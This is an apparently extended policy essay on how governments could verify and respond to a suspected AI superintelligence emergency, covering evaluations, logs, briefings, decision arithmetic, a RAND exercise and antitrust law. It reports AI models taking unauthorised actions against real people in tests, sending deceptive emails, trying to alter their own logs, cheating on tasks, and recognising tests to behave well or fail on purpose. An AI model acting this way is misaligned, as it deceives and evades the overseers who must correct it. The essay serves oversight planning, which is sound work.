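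Models seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. An official who saw only this result or only TasteVal might misjudge automated research, thinking it far off in the first case and already here in the second.

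Companies also have a measure that their computers produce automatically during training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to whatever came next. A lower loss means better predictions. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that each developer set limits based on loss and other measures, and cross them only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Officials could have a current figure within minutes. However, the loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models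 with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Figures from different companies are comparable only if they are measured on the same text.

### Published measures of conduct

AI agents sometimes cheat, for example by training on data the rules forbid, and testers can count how often they do. Even a low rate would matter inside a frontier developer. If its agents did 100,000 tasks a day and cheated on 1% of them, they would cheat on 1,000 tasks a day.

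Models might cheat at a quite different rate in real work than in tests, because cheating depends heavily on the task. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, which they attribute partly to careful design of the prompts and tasks. Their auditor was built on Opus 5.5, one of the models under test. People confirmed every case it flagged, but this check would not catch cheating that the auditor missed.

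Britain's AISI found more serious misconduct when it tested hacking skills in July. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintained software there. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the count doesn't show how often they would do this in normal use. It does show what the models could attempt, which may be more useful in an emergency than an average rate.

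Anthropic's August report rates risk in words instead. The company raised its rating for the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes environments" from "very low" to "low", according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that one of its safety benchmarks had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the limit for the benchmark to distinguish them. An official comparing two such ratings would need to know what evidence led the company to change from one to the other.

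### Checking a company's claims

CAISI or AISI could repeat the developer's tests. They would first have to confirm that they had the right model, because a company could hand over an older or more restricted version. One way is to compare a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights with that of the copies running in the data centre. The testers would also need the same tools and computing power that the company's own staff give the model, or they might underestimate its abilities.

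New tests take time. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had remote access to it for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In an emergency, testers would do better to repeat two or three of a developer's most alarming results than to start a broad programme of their own.

Testing can also be dangerous. The 19 unauthorised actions happened during a government body's evaluation. Meta's model broke into another company after Irregular, an outside testing firm, set up the test wrongly, which gave the model internet access. Officials should therefore test a suspected superintelligence where it already is, with every outside connection cut, instead of moving it to a government computer.

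Officials can use logs to see what a model did when nobody was deliberately testing it. They need the original logs, because a summary would include only what the company thought important. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had the right alerts but drew the wrong conclusions from them. The logs may also be unreliable, because OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records. Investigators should immediately copy the logs to a system that the models can't write to, and compare them with records from other sources, such as network equipment.

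Staff can explain what the logs leave out. Officials should separately interview a researcher, a security engineer and whoever was on call, and ask them the same questions. Comparing their answers can reveal disagreements that a single interview would miss. For example, the researcher might say the models work under close supervision, while the on-call engineer says nobody reads most of the alerts. The company's lawyers and managers should not be in the room, because employees might fear for their jobs.

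Inspectors already working inside the company could do all this faster. They would know where the records were and what an ordinary week looked like, so they might notice a change before anyone raised an alarm. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads.

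METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how much an outside evaluation depends on the terms of access. The evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could also redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not check the reasoning. A government inspector with a security clearance could see the same evidence and report it to officials without publishing it.

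Inspectors also need independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. But METR still depends on companies to invite it, and Anthropic did so while preparing to sell shares to the public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. A developer might have much stronger reasons to try in an emergency.

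Officials can use computing and power records to check a developer's claims without relying on its word. Suppose a company says it has stopped a training run on 100,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, demand at the site should fall by up to 140 megawatts, which the electricity supplier could see. Cloud companies that rent out the computers also have billing records. Neither source shows what the chips are doing, so a developer could hide a training run by reporting it as work for customers, or move it to another site. The records are therefore more useful for exposing a false claim that everything has stopped than for finding out what a model can do.

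### When a model recognises a test

Any test of conduct is weakened if the model can detect that it is being tested. A made-up company with three employees and an unguarded password can look as contrived to a model as to a person. A model disposed to avoid correction could behave well whenever it detected such signs, or hide an ability by failing on purpose. METR (2026) raised this concern about the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR worried that the model's awareness of evaluations could weaken the results and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected.

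Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could recognise the test and behave well. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Their test exposes nine out of ten dangerous models, and safe models always pass. If this model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. But suppose a dangerous model would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did. It would then pass 82% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), so a pass would lower the officials' estimate only from 20% to about 17%. Repeating the test would add little, because the model would probably recognise it for the same reasons each time.

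A failed test is informative even if the model may have recognised the test. If a model attacks a real organisation during a test, as the models at AISI did, it hardly matters whether the model thought the target was real, because the harm would be real either way. Officials should therefore act on failures but be cautious about treating passes as evidence of safety. Logs of ordinary work would be the best evidence of good conduct, because they involve no test for the model to recognise. But ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so even a long clean record does not show how it would behave if it had that chance.

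### The voluntary review before release

The US government already has an arrangement for examining some models, under an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order was meant to help government, developers and operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses in software, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so it concentrates on hacking. Officials assess a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model" (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, runs the classified tests, and its director makes the decision. A model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not qualify, even though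 it could be the first sign of an intelligence explosion.

Two months later, on 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House and agreed on the details in a framework that the administration does not plan to publish. Nolan pieced together much of it from press reports and people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release, and a group of officials from across the administration reviews it. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) instead reported that companies would give access at least 30 days before release.

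The public does not know the thresholds, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the models. The June order also imposes confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026). Test questions should be kept secret because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn withhold their tasks. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules on which models qualify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", and Representative Lori Trahan argued that the job belongs in a civilian agency that people can question.

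Smaller developers complain that only a handful of large companies took part in the discussions. Many of these smaller developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and which appear to be outside the framework. Some do not know whether they could submit a model, and fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Being excluded might also help them, because they would face fewer obstacles while they catch up. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The US government can download and test those models without permission, but not any stronger ones that the Chinese companies have not released.

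The framework would be of limited use in a superintelligence emergency. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, so they would not see the partly trained versions in which a jump in ability might first appear. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would face limits on using it. These precautions are sensible for a dangerous system, but they begin only when the company submits the model, and by then its staff may have been using it for research for months.

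## The questions to settle in the briefing

The first briefing will probably happen before anyone has finished checking the developer's evidence. The leader will still have to choose a next step, so the briefers must separate what they have confirmed from what they suspect. Eight questions cover most of what the leader needs, starting with what has happened. A leader who starts with the options may spend the meeting choosing a response to an unconfirmed event.

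The table gives a useful and an evasive answer to each question in an invented case, the theft of an unreleased model's weights.

| Question | Useful answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | "On Sunday night someone used an engineer's account to copy a model's weights to a server outside the company." | "There has been a serious incident involving a frontier system." |
| How sure are we? | "There is about a 90% chance that the thief got all of it. The outgoing traffic matches the size of the file, but nobody has found the copy." | "We can't rule it out." |
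| Who says so, and what do they gain? | "The company's head of security, who would rather we blamed a foreign state than the company's weak controls. The network supplier's records support the account." | "Credible sources." |
| Is it still going on? | "The copying stopped at 2:10 a.m. The company has closed the account, but the thief may have another." | "The situation is evolving." |
| Who else has the same capability? | "One other American developer, probably. We know little about unreleased Chinese models." | "America remains ahead." |
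| How long before options close? | "Three to ten days, if the thief still has to find enough chips to run the model." | "Time is short." |
| Which steps can we reverse? | "We can restore staff access in an hour. We can't take back a public accusation." | "All options are on the table." |
| Who disagrees? | "The FBI suspects a foreign service. The NSA thinks an employee sold the weights." | "The agencies broadly agree." |

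Most of the evasive answers could be true and would be hard to disprove later, which makes them tempting to a nervous official. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to put the main message first and not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Analysts must also describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, and say which of their own statements are facts, assumptions or judgments.

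The rules define "likely" as a 55 to 80% chance, "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%, and "almost no chance" as 1 to 5%. These ranges are useful for most intelligence questions but too coarse for this one, so the briefers should state probabilities as numbers. As the arithmetic below shows, a leader might reasonably act on a 4% chance of catastrophe and not on a 1% chance, but an analyst could describe both as "almost no chance".

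They should also say how well supported each estimate is. Two analysts might both put the chance of an emergency at 10%, one after studying three independent sets of records and the other after a single telephone call. The second estimate is much more likely to change tomorrow, so the leader has more reason to wait for more evidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. But "high confidence" is also unclear on its own. NIU, the intelligence agencies' own university, found that agencies used the term inconsistently because the rules had required analysts to state their confidence without defining the levels. The leader would learn more by asking what evidence is missing than by asking for a confidence level.

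Health officials gave President Gerald Ford an evasive answer of this kind in 1976, when they feared a swine flu pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair*, by Neustadt and Fineberg, describes how Ford committed the country to vaccinating almost everybody against a pandemic that never came. Through the summer his advisers kept saying that a pandemic was possible but that the probability was "unknown", and as long as they did, Ford had no grounds for changing course. Two of the most senior health officials were proud of refusing to give a number. According to the chapter *Reflections*, even subjective numbers would have helped, because when two experts give different numbers, somebody has to ask why.

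If experts still won't give a number, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest asking them a question that an adviser named Alexander raised at the time. Alexander asked, in effect, what evidence would make the officials change course, and what they would do instead. Any briefer who has thought about the problem should be able to answer it.

The same episode shows why officials should give each option its own deadline. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine almost immediately, but the government could have waited to decide whether to give it to people. The head of the Center for Disease Control put both decisions in one memo with a two-week deadline. He could have asked for the vaccine at once and made the injections depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. In an AI emergency, officials may have only minutes to secure the logs, while a decision about the whole industry could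 wait for a test result.

Each office that handles a draft has a reason to smooth over disagreement, so the leader may not hear about it. ODNI requires analysts to report significant differences between agencies. Neustadt and Fineberg warn that expert panels tend towards "group think" and overselling, and want competent scientists from outside the field to check the panel's logic. For a warning about AI, a statistician with no stake in the industry might spend an hour reviewing the evidence. The leader should also hear from the strongest dissenter in person.

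### A sample briefing

In this invented case, a developer called Larkfield has reported that its unreleased model now runs most of the company's research. The briefing takes about four minutes to read aloud.

> Tuesday, 7 a.m. Larkfield, an American developer, told us last night that an unreleased model now runs most of its AI research. We think there is about a 10% chance that this leads to a catastrophic loss of control unless someone intervenes. We need you to decide by noon whether to ask Larkfield to postpone tomorrow's training run until after Friday. After the chief executive called the science adviser at 9:40 last night, CAISI staff watched Larkfield list the jobs on its computers, which included 40,000 copies of the model in two data centres. The code history shows that the model wrote 94% of last month's changes to the training software, and that employees read one in nine of them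 before use. At our request, Larkfield shut down 500 copies in four minutes, and none restarted. The other 39,500 are still working. We infer that research is probably moving about three times as fast as in the spring, based on the company's own benchmark scores. We are also assuming that its list of copies is complete. If it isn't, we can conclude much less from the shutdown test. We don't know whether the model has hidden some of its work or whether someone outside Larkfield has the weights. At least one other American developer could be equally advanced, and nobody outside Larkfield has tested this model. Our main source is the chief executive, who is trying to raise $30 billion and would gain from seeming to be ahead, but the call also invites restrictions that could cost the company a great deal. An engineer we interviewed separately gave the same account. The case that there is no emergency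 is that people at Larkfield still choose the research goals and approve every training run. Much of the code the model writes is routine, and writing it is not the same as deciding what to build. The threefold speed-up may mostly reflect better tuning to the company's benchmarks. Monitoring has raised no alarm, and the copies stopped when staff told them to. On this view, Larkfield has a very productive tool and a chief executive who needs investors, and a long halt would help its rivals and protect nobody. In tomorrow's run, Larkfield will train a successor that the present model largely designed and that could take over the research in about 12 days. Larkfield can postpone the run and restart it within a day, but we could not take back a public announcement. By Friday, CAISI can ask Larkfield's researchers to explain and reproduce ten of the model's recent changes without its help. If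 they manage at least eight, our estimate will fall below 2.5%. If they manage fewer than five, it will rise above 50%. The science adviser's office puts the chance at 2%, because people still approve every run, while CAISI's lead tester puts it at 30%, because employees read so little of the code.

The person who writes the case against an emergency should believe it. An official who thinks it's wrong will tend to write a weak version, and the leader may then be reassured that the alternative has been considered. In this example, even the briefers think there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe is coming. The leader could agree with them and still ask Larkfield to wait until Friday, because postponing one run does little harm compared with the catastrophe it might prevent.

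### When acting is worthwhile

Choosing a response needs one more number than the rule for waking a leader, because most responses would prevent only part of the loss. As before, *p* is the probability that the warning is true, but *C* is now the cost of acting, *L* the whole loss if the catastrophe happens, and *r* the fraction of that loss that the action would avoid. Acting saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average, so it is worthwhile when

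*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that halting frontier training across the industry for several weeks would cost $50 billion, that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that the halt would avoid a fifth of that loss. The halt is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above $50 billion ÷ (0.2 × $10,000 billion), or 2.5%. At Larkfield, it would be worthwhile at the briefers' estimate of 10% or the lead tester's 30%, but not at the science adviser's 2%. The leader therefore need not settle the argument between 10% and 30%, but should find out why the science adviser's estimate is so much lower.

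The answer depends heavily on *r*. If the halt would avoid only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%. At 1% it is 50%, and at 0.5% the halt would not be worth doing even if everyone were certain of the danger. Yet *r* is probably the number officials know least about, since no government has ever tried to stop such a catastrophe. If officials spend the whole meeting arguing about how likely the danger is, they may neglect the more important question of whether their plan would work.

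Smaller steps have their own thresholds. Postponing Larkfield's run for three days might cost $100 million and avoid only 1% of the loss. Its threshold is 0.1%, so even the most sceptical official in the briefing should support it. But a step with a higher threshold can be worth more. At a 10% probability, the three-day delay is worth about $10 billion after costs, and the industry-wide halt about $150 billion. A leader who stopped at the first step everyone could accept might do far too little.

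### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula breaks down if the loss is infinite, as some people would say human extinction is. The threshold then falls to zero, and any action with the slightest chance of helping is worthwhile, whatever its downsides. The formula would also give infinite value to contradictory actions, such as stopping all American developers and helping them beat a more reckless rival, because either might prevent extinction.

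One way to keep the loss finite is to value lives as governments do when they set safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the standard US figure of about $10 million per life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones draws a rough comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of a year's output.

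At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. With that loss and the same $50 billion halt, the formula gives a threshold of about one in 14,000. The loss is now finite, but the calculation is not much more useful, because nobody can tell a one-in-14,000 chance of an unprecedented event from a one-in-a-million chance. Jones found that spending to reduce the risk was worthwhile in most of the cases he modelled, and the exceptions mainly combined a low risk with ineffective spending. When the possible loss is this large, a leader should ask for evidence specific to the case and an explanation of how the action would reduce the danger. Among the actions that meet both requirements, the best is usually the one that most reduces the chance of catastrophe, and cost matters mainly when two are about equally effective.

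Repeated false alarms would also reduce support for halts. At a probability of exactly 2.5%, the leader would order 40 halts on average for each real emergency. Together they would cost $2 trillion and avoid $2 trillion of loss. But long before the fortieth, companies would have stopped cooperating and voters would probably have chosen another leader.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates when to raise an alarm if false alarms make people stop listening. In its version of the fable, each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 each, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds $60 ÷ $600, or 10%, although as many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false. Roulston and Smith then assume that the villagers respond more often if the boy sets a higher threshold,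 because fewer of his alarms are false. The best threshold is about 58% if the villagers' response rate equals the threshold, every level of risk is equally common, and responding costs little compared with the possible loss. Setting the cost at 2.5% of the loss in their formula gives almost the same threshold.

A government that ignored every warning below 58% would take an extraordinary risk. Strong warnings are also rare in practice, and when Roulston and Smith allowed for this, raising the threshold for very impatient listeners reduced the average cost by less than 5%. A better remedy is to give the leader a probability with every warning and keep a record. About nine out of ten warnings given at 10% should turn out to be false, so a leader who knows this has no reason to lose faith after three false alarms. Officials can also respond to weak warnings with smaller steps, such as a three-day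 delay, and save the halt for stronger ones.

The formula so far also assumes that acting can only help. Some officials who chose mass vaccination in 1976 reasoned the same way. One participant told Neustadt and Fineberg that they saw only one harmful outcome, a pandemic without a vaccination programme. Vaccinating people seemed harmless even if no pandemic came. But the government later suspended the programme after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses patients and sometimes kills them.

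To allow for such harm, let *a* be the chance that the action causes a separate disaster and *M* the cost of that disaster. The threshold becomes (*C* + *aM*) / (*rL*). For example, a foreign government might see American officials taking control of data centres and conclude that the United States was about to use a superintelligence against it. If the halt had a 1% chance of starting a $5 trillion crisis in this way, its threshold would double to 5%. If the chance were 10%, the threshold would be 27.5%, and the briefers' estimate at Larkfield would no longer justify acting.

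Delay can be harmful even if nothing goes wrong. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that not developing superintelligence also carries risk, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If a week's halt delayed those cures by a week, and they would have saved everybody, about 1.2 million people would die because of the halt. But a leader who counts these lives must also count the 8 billion at risk in a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the halt would remove a fifth of that risk, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify it is still below 0.1%. Bostrom's argument is much stronger against a delay of many years. In many of his models, the best course is to move quickly towards the technology and pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than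 good.

Finally, the formula treats the decision as now or never, when a few days' wait might bring a decisive test. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, studied this choice using an outdoor event planned for Saturday. The organiser can cancel cheaply on Thursday or wait for Friday's better forecast, when cancelling will cost more. Let *p′* be the chance that Friday's forecast will make the organiser cancel, *C*₁ the cost of cancelling on Friday, and *p̂* the chance of bad weather if the event goes ahead. The expected cost of waiting is

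*p′C*₁ + (1 − *p′*)*p̂L*

The organiser should cancel on Thursday only if that costs less.

In an AI emergency, the main drawback of waiting is that the same action may work less well later. At Larkfield, ordering the industry-wide halt on Tuesday is worth $150 billion on average after costs. If a perfect test were available on Friday and the halt would still work as well, waiting would be worth $195 billion, because there is a 90% chance of avoiding a needless $50 billion halt. That advantage disappears if the delay cuts the share of the loss the halt would avoid from 20% to 15.5%.

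The test also has to be accurate. If it would catch only 80% of real emergencies and give a false alarm in 10% of the other cases, waiting would be worth about $151.5 billion, hardly more than acting at once, and almost any loss of effectiveness would make it the worse choice. Officials should therefore ask how often a "decisive" test is wrong before they agree to wait for it.

A small, reversible step can make waiting safer. If Larkfield postpones its training run, starting the halt on Friday should work nearly as well as starting it on Tuesday. Eisenhower had a similar option in 1944, when he postponed the D-Day landings by a day because of the weather. *D Minus Months* (Regnier and Feldmeier, 2022) shows that this choice depended on months of preparation. Planners had arranged to keep the decision open until the last possible hour so that he could use the critical forecasts.

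### The Robot Insurgency exercise

All these calculations assume that officials know what kind of emergency they face. If they don't, they could choose a response that would help in another kind of emergency but makes this one worse. Suppose a response would avoid 40% of the loss if an AI system had escaped, but increase the loss by 30% if a foreign government were attacking. If the two explanations are equally likely, the response avoids only 5% of the loss on average, and the threshold for a $50 billion response rises from 1.25% to 10%.

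RAND tested how people respond to this kind of uncertainty in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

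In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

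| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped, they wanted to work closely with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further, which a government could hardly do while preparing to fight China.

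The answer to "What happened?" should therefore include who did it, whether they meant to, and how likely the other explanations are. Many experts were wrong about who did it after the Hugging Face break-in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another exercise with a similar design, which the institute ran. The exercise began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer, then added signs of foreign interference.

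The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A leader could ask for such a list before anyone has identified the attacker. But even these steps need checking, because isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it or destroy evidence of who broke in.

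Every group also asked what similar attacks might follow. The players said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive action. A briefer who says only that the situation is "evolving" could therefore make an overreaction more likely. The players wanted to know which systems they could shut down individually and how each emergency measure would affect the economy. They had no good list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they used the government's standard list of critical sectors.

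Four runs can reveal a problem that planners had missed, but they can't show how often real officials would behave in the same way. If only half of all such groups would behave a certain way, four groups chosen at random would still all do so about 6% of the time. RAND did not choose its participants at random but invited people with an interest in AI or national security, two-thirds of whom were analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. RAND staff also wrote the scenario, adjusted it between runs and decided which parts of the discussion mattered most.

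The finding about blame is more convincing than most because the players explained why the responses conflicted, and anyone can check that reasoning. It doesn't show that identifying the attacker faster would have led to better decisions, since every group had the same information and there was no real outcome to judge their decisions against. Smith and colleagues suggested rerunning the scenario with players who could trace the attack quickly, which would at least show whether they chose differently. By the time Girven described the wider RAND series, the team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, enough to start looking for decisions that recur regardless of the crisis.

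## Who attends the meeting and which laws govern it

If the leader decides to bring in the companies, officials must choose whom to call and in what order to hear them. They also need to know what competitors can legally say to one another.

### Whom to invite

Each leading developer should send its chief executive, because only someone with authority over the whole company can promise on the spot to stop a training run or let inspectors in. The heads of research and security should come too, because they usually know things the chief executive may not, such as how many copies of a model are running or who can read the weights.

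Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google can check whether a run on their computers has stopped, and can cut off access if the developer can't stop it. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for training, knows roughly who has bought enough of them to run a stolen model. These suppliers have conflicts of interest, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

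Testers from CAISI can tell the leader whether a company's account is technically plausible. They may already know some of the models, since several developers have promised them early access, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access*. The meeting should also include at least two outside experts who have no job, shares or research money from any developer. Such people are scarce, so officials may have to settle for a professor of computer security and spend an hour briefing them first.

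If five developers each sent three people, and four suppliers, two testers and two experts also came, the meeting would have 23 people before counting officials. In a group that size, executives tend to read prepared statements. It would be better to seat only the chief executives and a few senior officials at the main table, while the technical staff compare evidence in the next room.

A small meeting leaves out companies that matter. Smaller developers resented their exclusion from the August talks on testing models before release, and any restrictions the largest companies accepted in an emergency could also keep newcomers out of the market. Critics suspect the large companies want this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump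 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Exclusion also creates blind spots. Developers of open-weight models have watched strangers copy their models and strip out the safeguards, which is useful experience after a theft. And if the invited companies stop while another carries on, the other may take the lead. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

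One compromise is to give a single seat to an open-weight developer and call the other American companies the same day. Foreign developers are harder to include. Officials could call Mistral, a French company, directly, but DeepSeek would probably report such a call to the Chinese government. Inviting a Chinese developer therefore amounts to telling Beijing, so the leader should make that decision rather than whoever draws up the guest list.

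### Why the companies should be questioned separately first

Before anyone meets, officials should tell each company in writing to preserve its records, including staff messages. Many computer systems delete old logs automatically, so officials must also tell the company to switch this off. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun.

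Officials should then ask the companies the same questions separately, at the same hour if possible. In the hypothetical Larkfield case, they would ask each rival how much of its own research its models run and what it has heard about Larkfield. A government team would list the points on which the accounts differ and raise them with the companies. This might take a day if the questions are ready in advance. The chief executives should meet only after it is done.

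Holding the joint meeting before separate ones would make the companies' reports weaker evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that several developers have automated most of their research. Each company has a 70% chance of reporting this if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. One report raises the officials' estimate to about 44%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 84%. But if the second executive is only going along with what the first said, the estimate should stay at 44%. In a joint meeting, the officials would not know whether the second report was independent.

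A joint meeting would also show every company which rival was ahead, and the others might speed up in response. An executive with something to hide could learn from the discussion which records looked bad. Rivals that compared their research plans might create evidence for an antitrust case.

Companies may already have talked to each other before officials call, so officials should ask each one what it has discussed with the others. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

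If a system is spreading between networks, a shared call between the companies' security teams should come first. They would need to hold it within the hour to share lists of the internet addresses and stolen accounts the system was using. The chief executives do not need to join, and officials can question each company separately afterwards.

### Whether a government can make them come

An American president can invite company heads but has no general power to summon them. Congress and some agencies can issue subpoenas, but lawyers can contest these for weeks, and a witness under subpoena may do no more than answer the questions.

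Officials can apply pressure instead. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei in February, officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). They did so to get unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models, but they could make similar threats if an executive declined an invitation. Most executives would probably come without being threatened, because refusing would look like admitting that something was wrong.

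Chinese officials have more formal power. China's Cybersecurity Law lets them call in the head of a network operator when they find a serious security risk, and the company must then make the changes they require. In November 2020, regulators summoned Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale the next day. The head of a Chinese AI developer would surely attend, but an executive who fears punishment has a strong reason to play down an accident.

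### Antitrust law

Chief executives who meet in an emergency may want to agree on a slowdown at the meeting itself, which could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an output limit, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

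A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the industry.

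The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the contracts are easier to defend than a pact between the companies, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. It is also the most likely to work, because it can include inspections and penalties for cheating, but those features would prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

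Felstead warned in June that companies could face years of litigation, including class actions for triple damages. Less than three months later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed such a suit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

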